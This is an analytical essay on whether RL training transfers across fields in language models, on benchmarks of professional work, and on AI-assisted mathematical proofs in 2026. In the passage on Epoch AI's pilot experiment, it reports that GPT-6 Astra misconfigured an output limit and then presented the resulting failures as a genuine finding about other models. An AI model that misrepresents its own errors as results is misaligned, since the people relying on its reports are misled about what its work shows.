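Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, largely avoided the format problem by first training a 4-billion-weight model on 14 million worked examples from many subjects. They then trained separate copies with reinforcement learning, each in one of five areas: mathematics, code, science, following instructions, or agent tasks, in which a model uses software to get something done. The table gives the ratio for each combination.

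| Field practised | Gain inside (points) | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.4 | – | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Code | 8.0 | 0.59 | – | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Science | 5.8 | 1.18 | 0.25 | – | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Instructions | 16.3 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.25 | – | 0.03 |
| Agent tasks | 9.1 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 | – |

The median of the 20 ratios is 0.22. Only one is negative, so this model lost much less performance than the ones Hu and colleagues trained. Mathematics scores rose after practice in every field. Science practice even raised them more than it raised science scores, partly because one of the two science tests was so hard that every version of the model scored below 8 percent.

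Training in other fields barely improved models' performance on agent tasks, although training on agent tasks improved performance in every other field. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill in formal logic does not turn into the practical sequences of steps needed to use software. Finding a long proof arguably takes planning, so the result is some evidence against the view that training on mathematics teaches models to plan in other settings. However, the study had only one agent test, which checks whether a model calls software functions correctly.

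In the same study, one model trained on all five fields together performed about as well as the best combination of the separately trained copies and used 64 percent as much computing time. That saving of about a third is much smaller than it would be if almost all the computing time went into general ability that had to be trained only once, though five fields may be too few to reveal larger savings.

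### Practice in a simulated company

Practice on office work may prepare a model for other office work better than mathematics does. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and environments to AI developers, tested this with a simulated computer-parts retailer. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the retailer's more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and policies, which a model searches and changes with 23 tools. In a typical task, the model has to check whether a customer's parts fit together, recommend a replacement in the right order and calculate the new price.

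Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and another AI model graded each attempt by how many it met. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They tested it on 150 tasks left out of training and on outside benchmarks.

| Test | Before | After | Transfer ratio | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
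| Corecraft tasks not used in training | 25.4% | 36.8% | – | 15% |
| Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% | 0.65 | 24% |
| Long tasks in 32 software applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 0.60 | 8% |
| Several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 0.18 | 24% |

The last column shows a weakness of the transfer ratio. A model that already scores 91 percent can gain at most nine points, so even a large reduction in its failures may produce a small ratio. Training in Corecraft halved the failures on tests with several function calls, but the ratio is only 0.40.

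The results on the long tasks are the most interesting because many of those tasks, such as grading students' assignments and managing servers, have little to do with selling computer parts. After training, the model completed 19 of the 108 tasks in all three attempts, up from 10, and took about 33 turns per task instead of 28. Mehta and colleagues found that it had learned to break tasks into steps, apply conditions such as date limits correctly, and write more complete replies. Those habits are useful in many offices, and these results are the best direct evidence for the laboratories' bet on varied RL environments.

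The study is also a company's report on its own product. Mehta and colleagues trained one model once and did not train another copy in a simpler or cheaper environment for comparison, so the experiment cannot support their view that realism and expert-written criteria made the training transfer. Teaching any model to keep searching and check its work might have had a similar effect. The trained model also remained poor at monitoring computer systems, where it passed 13 percent of the long tasks, and the researchers accept that some skills may need their own training.

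Training a model to use a tool in one subject can also improve its results in others. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught models to write and run short programs while solving mathematics problems. They then tested the models on science questions, theorem questions and a mixed set that included business and philosophy. The 7-billion-weight model gained 37.0 points in mathematics and 8.4 on the other tests, or 0.23 points for each point gained in mathematics. For the 32-billion-weight model, the ratio was 0.19.

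When the smaller model was given the tool without training in how to use it, its average on the three general tests fell from 44.7 to 38.7 percent. With training, the average rose to 53.2 percent. The model had to learn when to run a calculation and how to use the result, and it could apply this skill in chemistry as well as algebra. The gain was smallest, about three points, on graduate-level science questions, where a calculator is less help to someone who doesn't know the science.

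### Learning how to learn

All these experiments measure how well a model performs a new task immediately. Ngo's argument depends more on how quickly it adapts.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces seven families of text games to study how models trained in one field perform in another. A model plays a series of games that share a hidden rule. In one family, it has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always 137 or 793. A player who doesn't know this should keep halving the range, which can take nine guesses. After a few games, an attentive player will notice that the same numbers recur and try those first.

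The three commercial models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often failed to adapt. They sometimes did not look for a pattern, or noticed one but did not use it reliably. When given explicit information about the rule, they could also rely on it too heavily and play worse.

Mittal and colleagues then trained models with rewards for whole series of games, so that gathering information early could help them later. The models improved at games with hidden rules they had not seen, and at families of games left out of the training. To find out why, the researchers had one model play the first part of a series and another take over with the full record of play. The second model did better when a trained model had played the opening games, which shows that training improved exploration. Trained models also did better than untrained ones when given the same record, so training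 had also improved how well they used the information.

It therefore seems possible to teach models a general habit of looking for patterns. However, the games are tiny and each has a neat, discoverable rule, whereas an accountant joining a new firm has to learn hundreds of local customs, some of them contradictory. Training that revealed only whether each game was won or lost transferred more reliably than training that revealed the answers. If that extends beyond games, practice environments that explain every mistake could prepare models less well for workplaces that don't.

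### From small models to the leading ones

In the training experiments with published before-and-after scores, every model except GLM 4.6 had at most 32 billion weights, and most of the detailed results come from much smaller ones. Larger models know more, so training in one field might bring out more of their knowledge in others. So far there is little sign that size alone raises the ratio. Cheng and colleagues saw very similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion weights, and the ratio for tool use was slightly lower in the larger model. Hu and colleagues also found no clear benefit from size, but their comparison includes the Absolute Zero models with suspiciously low starting scores, and in one case the larger model had a different base model.

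The variety of training is a bigger difference. An experiment with 40,000 mathematics problems does not test Amodei's claim that skills generalise when training is broad.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to a test of this when they trained models on 92,000 problems from all six of their fields and evaluated them on two benchmarks outside those fields. They compared these models with ones that other researchers had trained on narrower material.

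| Model | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Mixed questions (LiveBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Six fields, 7 billion weights | 35.8% | 18.6% |
| Three narrower models, 7 billion weights | 32.7–39.6% | 12.6–19.8% |
| Six fields, 32 billion weights | 55.5% | 34.3% |
| Two narrower models, 32 billion weights | 38.3–55.3% | 28.3–28.8% |

Training on six fields gave the smaller model no advantage over its best rival. The larger model led by more than five points on LiveBench's mixed questions, as Amodei would hope. But LiveBench includes mathematics and programming, which were among the training fields, and the rival models differed in more than the breadth of their training. Six fields is also very few compared with the range a leading laboratory trains on.

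Leading models are at least getting better at learning during a task. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) reports on 134 long tasks, from scientific problems to games, in which five models worked for at least 12 hours and received feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, a model's best score after *t* hours closely followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢd / *t*)^*β*)

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the highest score it would eventually approach, *t*ₘᵢd is the time it needs to reach half of that, and *β* determines how sudden the improvement is. One long run produced better results than several fresh starts, so the models were using their experience and not just getting more chances to be lucky. Across models released since September 2025, the speed of learning doubled about every three months. That is the ability Ngo's argument needs, but the study cannot show where it came from. Developers may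 have trained the newer models on many long tasks of the same kinds.

The laboratories have the necessary records, and sometimes comment on abilities they did not aim for. Anthropic has said that Claude Sonnet 5's cybersecurity skill probably came from its general capabilities. This is plausible given these experiments, in which skills carried over best between tasks that share steps. Anthropic's statement is much weaker support for transfer to a distant profession such as diplomacy.

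Such a general statement also leaves out the size of the effect, which cannot be calculated from published scores. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's results rose by 14.6 points on very hard mathematics and by 12.1 on turning software flaws into attacks. Dividing the second gain by the first gives 0.83, but this is a transfer ratio only if OpenAI trained the newer model harder in mathematics and gave it no extra practice in security. To measure the actual ratio, a laboratory would have to train two versions of a model, one with security exercises and one without, and publish the scores of both.

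## How models perform on real professional tasks

Researchers test whether models can do a profession's work to the standard its practitioners accept by giving them assignments from professional life and grading the results. Training experiments can show whether a skill spreads from one field to another, but they don't measure performance against that standard. In the autumn of 2026, the best scores on tests of professional work ranged from about 11 to about 75 percent. The same few models produced most of these scores, so the range reflects differences between the tests at least as much as differences between the models.

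### Tests that compare AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, which take a professional about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and must prepare a quote, using a price list and World Health Organization standards that it has to find online. Other experts compare the model's file with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. *ShellBench* (2026) describes these comparisons as blinded, meaning the experts don't know which file came from the AI.

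In February 2026 the top model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60 percent of the comparisons and tied 14 percent. Several generations of models have appeared since. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs its own version of GDPval and ranks newer models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. By autumn 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856), according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, a judge should therefore prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's about 82 percent of the time:

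1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 0.82

The ratings compare models only with one another. In the version Brand and Burnham describe, the judge was an AI model that saw no human work, so the scores do not measure how far the leading models have surpassed GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent.

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their total value at $144,000. The projects include animations, floor plans, 3D models and musical arrangements, because judges had to be able to see or hear the result. The index measures success by the automation rate, the share of projects for which human judges consider the AI's work at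 least as good as the freelancer's.

In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 automated 38 projects in an index of digital work, or 15.8 percent of the total, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best system automated six when the index came out less than a year earlier. Part of the rise came from a better set-up, which now gives models up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticises drafts as a demanding client would.

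The failures are often visible only to someone who opens the files. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed.

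### Tests that check answers against requirements

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, built APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks. According to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), investment banking, law and management consulting have 160 tasks each. A model might have to decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains another client's documents and other countries' privacy laws. The tasks take people about two hours each, and roughly nine in ten answers are text. An AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and accepts or rejects the answer.

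The top score rose from 30 percent in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 75.5 percent in September, for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives a margin of error of 4.7 points). Mercor released a new version of the test in between, so the scores may not be strictly comparable.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) cover more of the economy in *Agents' Last Exam*. They divided computer-based work into 55 subfields and asked experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. Scripts grade most of the results, usually in two stages. For example, a model that writes instructions for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished surface would be. In June 2026 the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, earned full marks on 24.0 percent of the public tasks. No system completed more than one of the 38 hardest.

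Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests models on 50 tax assignments, with a median of 30 files each, including draft returns, contracts and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. An attempt passes if it satisfies at least 95 percent of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate in October, at 10.8 percent.

In one assignment, a woman called Anna had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. GPT-6 Astra correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But the break requires an owner to have lived in the property for two of the previous five years, so Anna would lose it if the sale was delayed past around the end of August 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 identified this deadline in all five of its attempts, and Astra in none of its five. In another assignment, Opus told a separating couple,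 without checking, that they were not legally married, and based its pension advice on that assumption.

GDPx, the last of the six tests, deliberately leaves out most of the economy and covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain in *GDPx* that they chose these fields because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few areas where extra ability is worth a lot. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, worked with 14 specialist data suppliers on 206 tasks. The best model scored 12 percent at the start of November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place by the end of the month, despite doing badly at software engineering.

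| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations | Experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's, or call a tie | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human judges rate the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law, consulting | An AI judge accepts the answer | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, September) |
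| Agents' Last Exam | 55 subfields | The work earns full marks, usually from a script | 24.0% (GPT-5.5 in Codex, June) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Eight areas of tax | The work meets at least 95% of the criteria | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, October) |
| GDPx | 11 fields | The model solves specialist tasks that defeat most models | 12% (November) |

### Scores of 75 and 12 percent in the same autumn

The scores of 75.5 percent on APEX-Agents and 12 percent on GDPx came little more than a month apart, and both tests include finance and law. The gap is even wider in those two fields, as Kan and colleagues report that nearly every model scored zero on their finance and legal tasks.

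Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a model can do 750 of the 1,000 assignments that pass through a bank in a month. A tester who picks 100 at random will accurately report a score of about 75 percent, and one who picks 100 from the 250 that the model fails will just as accurately report zero. Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to create tasks that current models solve less than 20 percent of the time. Mercor's experts also made their tasks harder by trying them on models, but they used an earlier generation, and a task that is difficult for AI could become routine in less than a year.

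Training on similar tasks may explain some of the rest, since all 480 original APEX-Agents tasks were public and developers could study them. Mercor has tested for this problem on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, by writing new questions of the same kind. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6 percent on the original questions and 73.0 on the new ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a point behind on the original questions, fell to 48.2. The new questions may be harder, but the near-equal scores on the original ones had hidden a large difference between the two models. Sun and colleagues guard against such training by publishing only about a tenth of their tasks.

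Results also depend on how the work is graded. An AI judge can check fairly reliably whether a legal answer contains the right facts, which is most of what APEX-Agents requires, but finished products are harder to grade. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models' work matched those of human judges. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. Like the models it graded, the judge was weak at using 3D software, which it needed to expose the false bathroom picture.

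Safety filters explain much less of the low scores. Developers block some answers on cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI do what people intend), which are three of the 11 fields, and Kan and colleagues say this lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But even if the filters had blocked every answer in those three fields, a model scoring 12 percent overall would have averaged only 16.5 percent in the other eight, with each field counted equally (12 × 11 / 8).

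The companies behind these tests also have a commercial interest in the results. Surge AI and SemiAnalysis's partners supply training material to AI developers, so a test that reveals large weaknesses is good advertising for them. OpenAI, which created GDPval, benefits when models do well on it. These interests are a reason to pay more attention to the particular mistakes than to the percentages, though they don't make the scores wrong.

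### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has less to gain from either result, and it knows exactly what it expects of its staff. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho made a first attempt at testing AI agents on this kind of work, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*. He gave them three tasks that people had done at Epoch, mostly from his own work. The agents failed all three, though he expected AI agents to succeed at them by the end of the decade.

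Epoch tried again in October with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another, on a scale where 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

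Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65 percent. Yet according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did best at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

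The most instructive mistake came in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce. As a result, 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up, raised the limit and run the experiment again.

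The error did not come from a lack of specialist knowledge. Programmers constantly ask whether a strange result is real or caused by their own mistake, and GPT-6 Astra has been trained extensively in programming, but the habit did not carry over to research design in this case. That counts against the view that practice on checkable tasks teaches general good judgement, although a single case is weak evidence and the same model might well catch the error next time. OpenAI credits Astra with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work, which could still be true, since a model can outperform every other model and still fall short of a competent employee.

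Fable 5.1 failed less badly on a design task. It had many examples of Epoch's style but put so much information into one graphic that the result was hard to read. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple chart.

Epoch had to remove another task, making a basic chart, because AI had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The finding that no output met the standard therefore excludes the one task where AI output usually meets it. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, AI will keep failing the test even as it takes over more of the work.

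The study's conditions were also harsher than those a new employee faces, since managers often return a newcomer's first draft to be fixed. A model that could use such comments might have met the standard on a second or third attempt, though someone would have had to spend time reviewing its work. And 11 tasks at an organisation that studies AI are a small sample of professional work. The result has held up with newer models, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others in November, and none met the standard. The two in the title had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even the models with the highest general capability then available were not competent at these tasks.

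### Why most of a task is not enough

A professional's output usually has to meet all of its requirements. A tax return with nine correct sections and one wrong one is a wrong return. If a piece of work has ten independent requirements and a model meets each of them 95 percent of the time, it meets all ten about 60 percent of the time:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All 10 met | All 30 met |
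|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

The last two rows show why a small improvement in reliability can matter a lot. Raising the success rate on each requirement from 95 to 99 percent makes little difference to the score on a test that awards partial marks, but it raises the share of flawless 30-part reports from about a fifth to about three-quarters.

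Requirements on real tasks are rarely independent. A model that misinterprets the client's question will fail several of them together, and one that interprets it correctly may meet them all. Flawless work is therefore more common than the table suggests. On the easiest group of tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 64.7 percent and earned full marks on 38.1 percent of tasks. If each task had ten independent requirements, each met 64.7 percent of the time, the model would have earned full marks on about 1 percent.

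Small changes to a pass rule also have large effects. Suppose a task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 95 percent of the time. The model will meet all 20 in 36 percent of attempts. If the rule allows one miss, as Surge AI's 95 percent threshold would, the pass rate doubles to 74 percent. The same calculation suggests that the 10.8 percent pass rate on tax work is compatible with a model that meets about 82 percent of the criteria, which would have given readers a very different impression of the same work as a headline score. This is only an illustration, because Surge's tasks will differ in their number of criteria.

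A model also has to succeed repeatedly at the same task. *ShellBench* lists APEX-Agents as reporting "pass^8", which in other benchmarks means the share of tasks that a model completes in all of eight attempts. If Sonnet 5.5 had the same 75.5 percent chance of success on each task, it would complete only about 11 percent of them in all eight attempts. If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, its pass^8 would be 75.5 percent. An employer would much prefer the second case, because the failures would be predictable.

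An unreliable model can still save labour. Suppose a professional takes seven hours to write a report and one hour to check an AI's version, and starts from scratch whenever the check fails. If 60 percent of the AI's reports pass, the average time falls to 3.8 hours (1 + 0.4 × 7). If only 12 percent pass, it rises to nearly 7.2 hours, which is longer than working without the AI. The break-even pass rate is the checking time divided by the working time, here one-seventh or about 14 percent. It would be lower if the professional could repair a bad draft, and higher if some errors slipped through the check. A firm could therefore need fewer people for work that no model can yet finish unaided. It could also gain nothing from a model with a high average score if finding the model's errors takes as long as doing the work.

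### One model in many kinds of work

Claude Opus 5.5 took several of these tests in the same few months.

| Test | Work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law, consulting | 73.5% |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 67.6% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting | 61.8% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax | 9.2% |
| GDPx | Finance and law | about 0% |

Accountancy and tax are closely related professions, so the model's fall from 61.8 to 9.2 percent mostly reflects differences between the tests rather than in its command of the two fields. The models' ranking is much steadier than their scores, with Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 taking the top three places on both APEX-Agents and the tax test. General capability predicts fairly well which model will do best at professional work, but not whether that model will be good enough for an employer.

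Differences between occupations are easier to see within one test. Sun and colleagues calculated average scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in each area of work. Both models did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, averaging between about 55 and 85 percent. Business and legal work came next at 50 to 55 percent, and education was below 25. Some of this spread may come from harder tasks in some areas, but without scores for human professionals, nobody can separate task difficulty from model ability. The researchers suspect that training is partly responsible, because developers give models far more practice in work that resembles programming than in specialised professions. If so, programming skills have only partly carried over to other work. GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of work with typed commands, but earned full marks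 on only 23.3 percent of the professional tasks that could also be done with typed commands.

Sun and colleagues also examined why an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed. In about three-quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, and they conclude that it lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out a plan. It tended to write its own quick program where an expert would have used the profession's usual software. This fits the idea that planning carries over more easily than a profession's facts and customs. In Epoch's pilot experiment, by contrast, the model had the knowledge but used poor judgement. Both problems could well be common, and further general training may do little to fix the lack of knowledge.

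Models from the same developer also tend to have similar strengths. Kan and colleagues found that these similarities were sometimes very close, and that Opus 5.5 led in chip design and quantitative trading while GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and AI research. Choices about training data are a natural explanation, as with the Claude pattern in Burnham's analysis, though safety filters also affect results in some fields.

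On the freelance projects, models' success had little to do with how long the work took people. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

### Occupations that nobody has tested

Even together, these tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the O*NET database, which divides work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor counts a task as covered if an AI model matches it to at least five test questions, and an occupation as covered if it has at least one covered task. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations and 924 tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

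| Group of occupations | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Law | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Coverage within each occupation is also thin, averaging about four tasks out of about 20 by these figures. For lawyers, O*NET lists 22 tasks, including drafting contracts, presenting evidence in court and supervising assistants. A high score on drafting contracts does not show how well a model would present evidence in court. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reviews his early use of Claude Fable 5.2 and calls it "almost" a general intelligence for intellectual work on a computer, but adds that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

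Mercor calls the results provisional, and the map probably understates how much researchers have tested. Mercor chose only 29 benchmarks, limited the number for each group of occupations, and left out tests that leading models have already mastered. AI may therefore do well on some tasks that appear untested. Much of the remaining work is physical, which tests of office software could not cover.

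Gaps in benchmark coverage still limit what anyone can conclude from the scores. Benchmark makers have concentrated on occupations with large total wages, so they test lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, which AI could affect just as much. Sun and colleagues point out that developers tend to train for the most closely watched tests. A model may therefore do better in law than in a neglected occupation of the same difficulty. But it could also do worse in law than in a clerk's job, because test makers look for hard problems and much of a clerk's work may be easier.

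Neglected occupations could also provide the kind of unfamiliar task Burnham wanted to test models on. If a new model did a court clerk's work well the first time anyone measured it, transfer from other fields would be a likely explanation.

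## Evidence from science

By Mercor's count, benchmarks cover only a quarter of scientific occupations, so much of the evidence about AI as a scientist comes from actual research. A scientist chooses a question, forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, analyses the results, proves or checks them, and persuades colleagues. AI has advanced furthest in proof, and in 2026 it solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. The evidence on laboratory work is older and much less impressive.

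### Choosing a question and a line of attack

People had usually chosen the question long before AI answered it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős (OpenAI, 2026). Staff had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. OpenAI said that deciding which problems matter is work for people.

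The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, with about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. As *n* grows, this exponent falls towards 1, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* stays fixed however large *n* becomes. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

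Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. Number theorists knew these systems well but were surprised that they mattered in plane geometry. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom explained that people missed the solution partly because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong and attempt a disproof.

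The model therefore chose a line of attack that experts had neglected, and making such choices is part of a scientist's judgement. But the choice was less risky for the model than for a mathematician, who may lose a year trying to prove Erdős wrong. A developer can have a model try many unlikely approaches and keep the one that works.

In August, Claude came a little closer to finding its own research question when it identified an unplanned result as worth reporting. It failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it found a related result, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Outside mathematics, the models in Epoch AI's tests were better at suggesting research directions than at planning experiments.

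Published successes also don't show how often models fail. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results that an early version of Astra achieved in fields from geometry to lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. He also mentioned that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens when Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in cryptography, so costs vary widely.

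### Proof and checking

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for this number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude.

Claude is a general-purpose model, but in this case it had an expert guide. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right situation to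 try them in. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For instance, the proof repeats an operation called a theta lift many times, and Claude suggested that a sum of length *X* needed √*X* repetitions. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. Alpöge's account supports that, but also suggests that he did less of the work towards the end. Giving the same model to a less expert guide would better test how much he contributed.

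The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within a day, using four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same output.
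3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and not something similar but easier.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of these checkers come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two shapes are topologically the same if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions, and smoothly the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions. The function *y* = *x*³ meets the first condition but not the second, because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space that is topologically the same as the ordinary sphere is also smoothly the same as it. OpenAI's model constructed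 counterexamples, called "exotic" spheres.

To prove that a sphere is exotic, the model had to rule out every possible smooth map to the ordinary sphere. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that is equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same, so if it differs, no such map exists. One of the model's two proofs uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues. Morrison (2026) says in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this proof follows a programme Morrison helped develop. People had therefore supplied important tools and a plan, and the model completed the work.

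GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof takes the other route, which uses objects called monopoles. Lean accepted the proof with only the standard axioms. The proof covers only one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. OpenAI attributes the papers to an unnamed internal model, so outsiders cannot tell how general that model is or how much mathematics training it had.

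Checking proofs used to be much slower. When an internal model attempted ten research-level problems in February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. AI now does much of the translation into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task for which mathematicians had started a multi-year effort in 2024. AI can also help find errors in proofs written in ordinary prose. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared online, and Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in it within hours.

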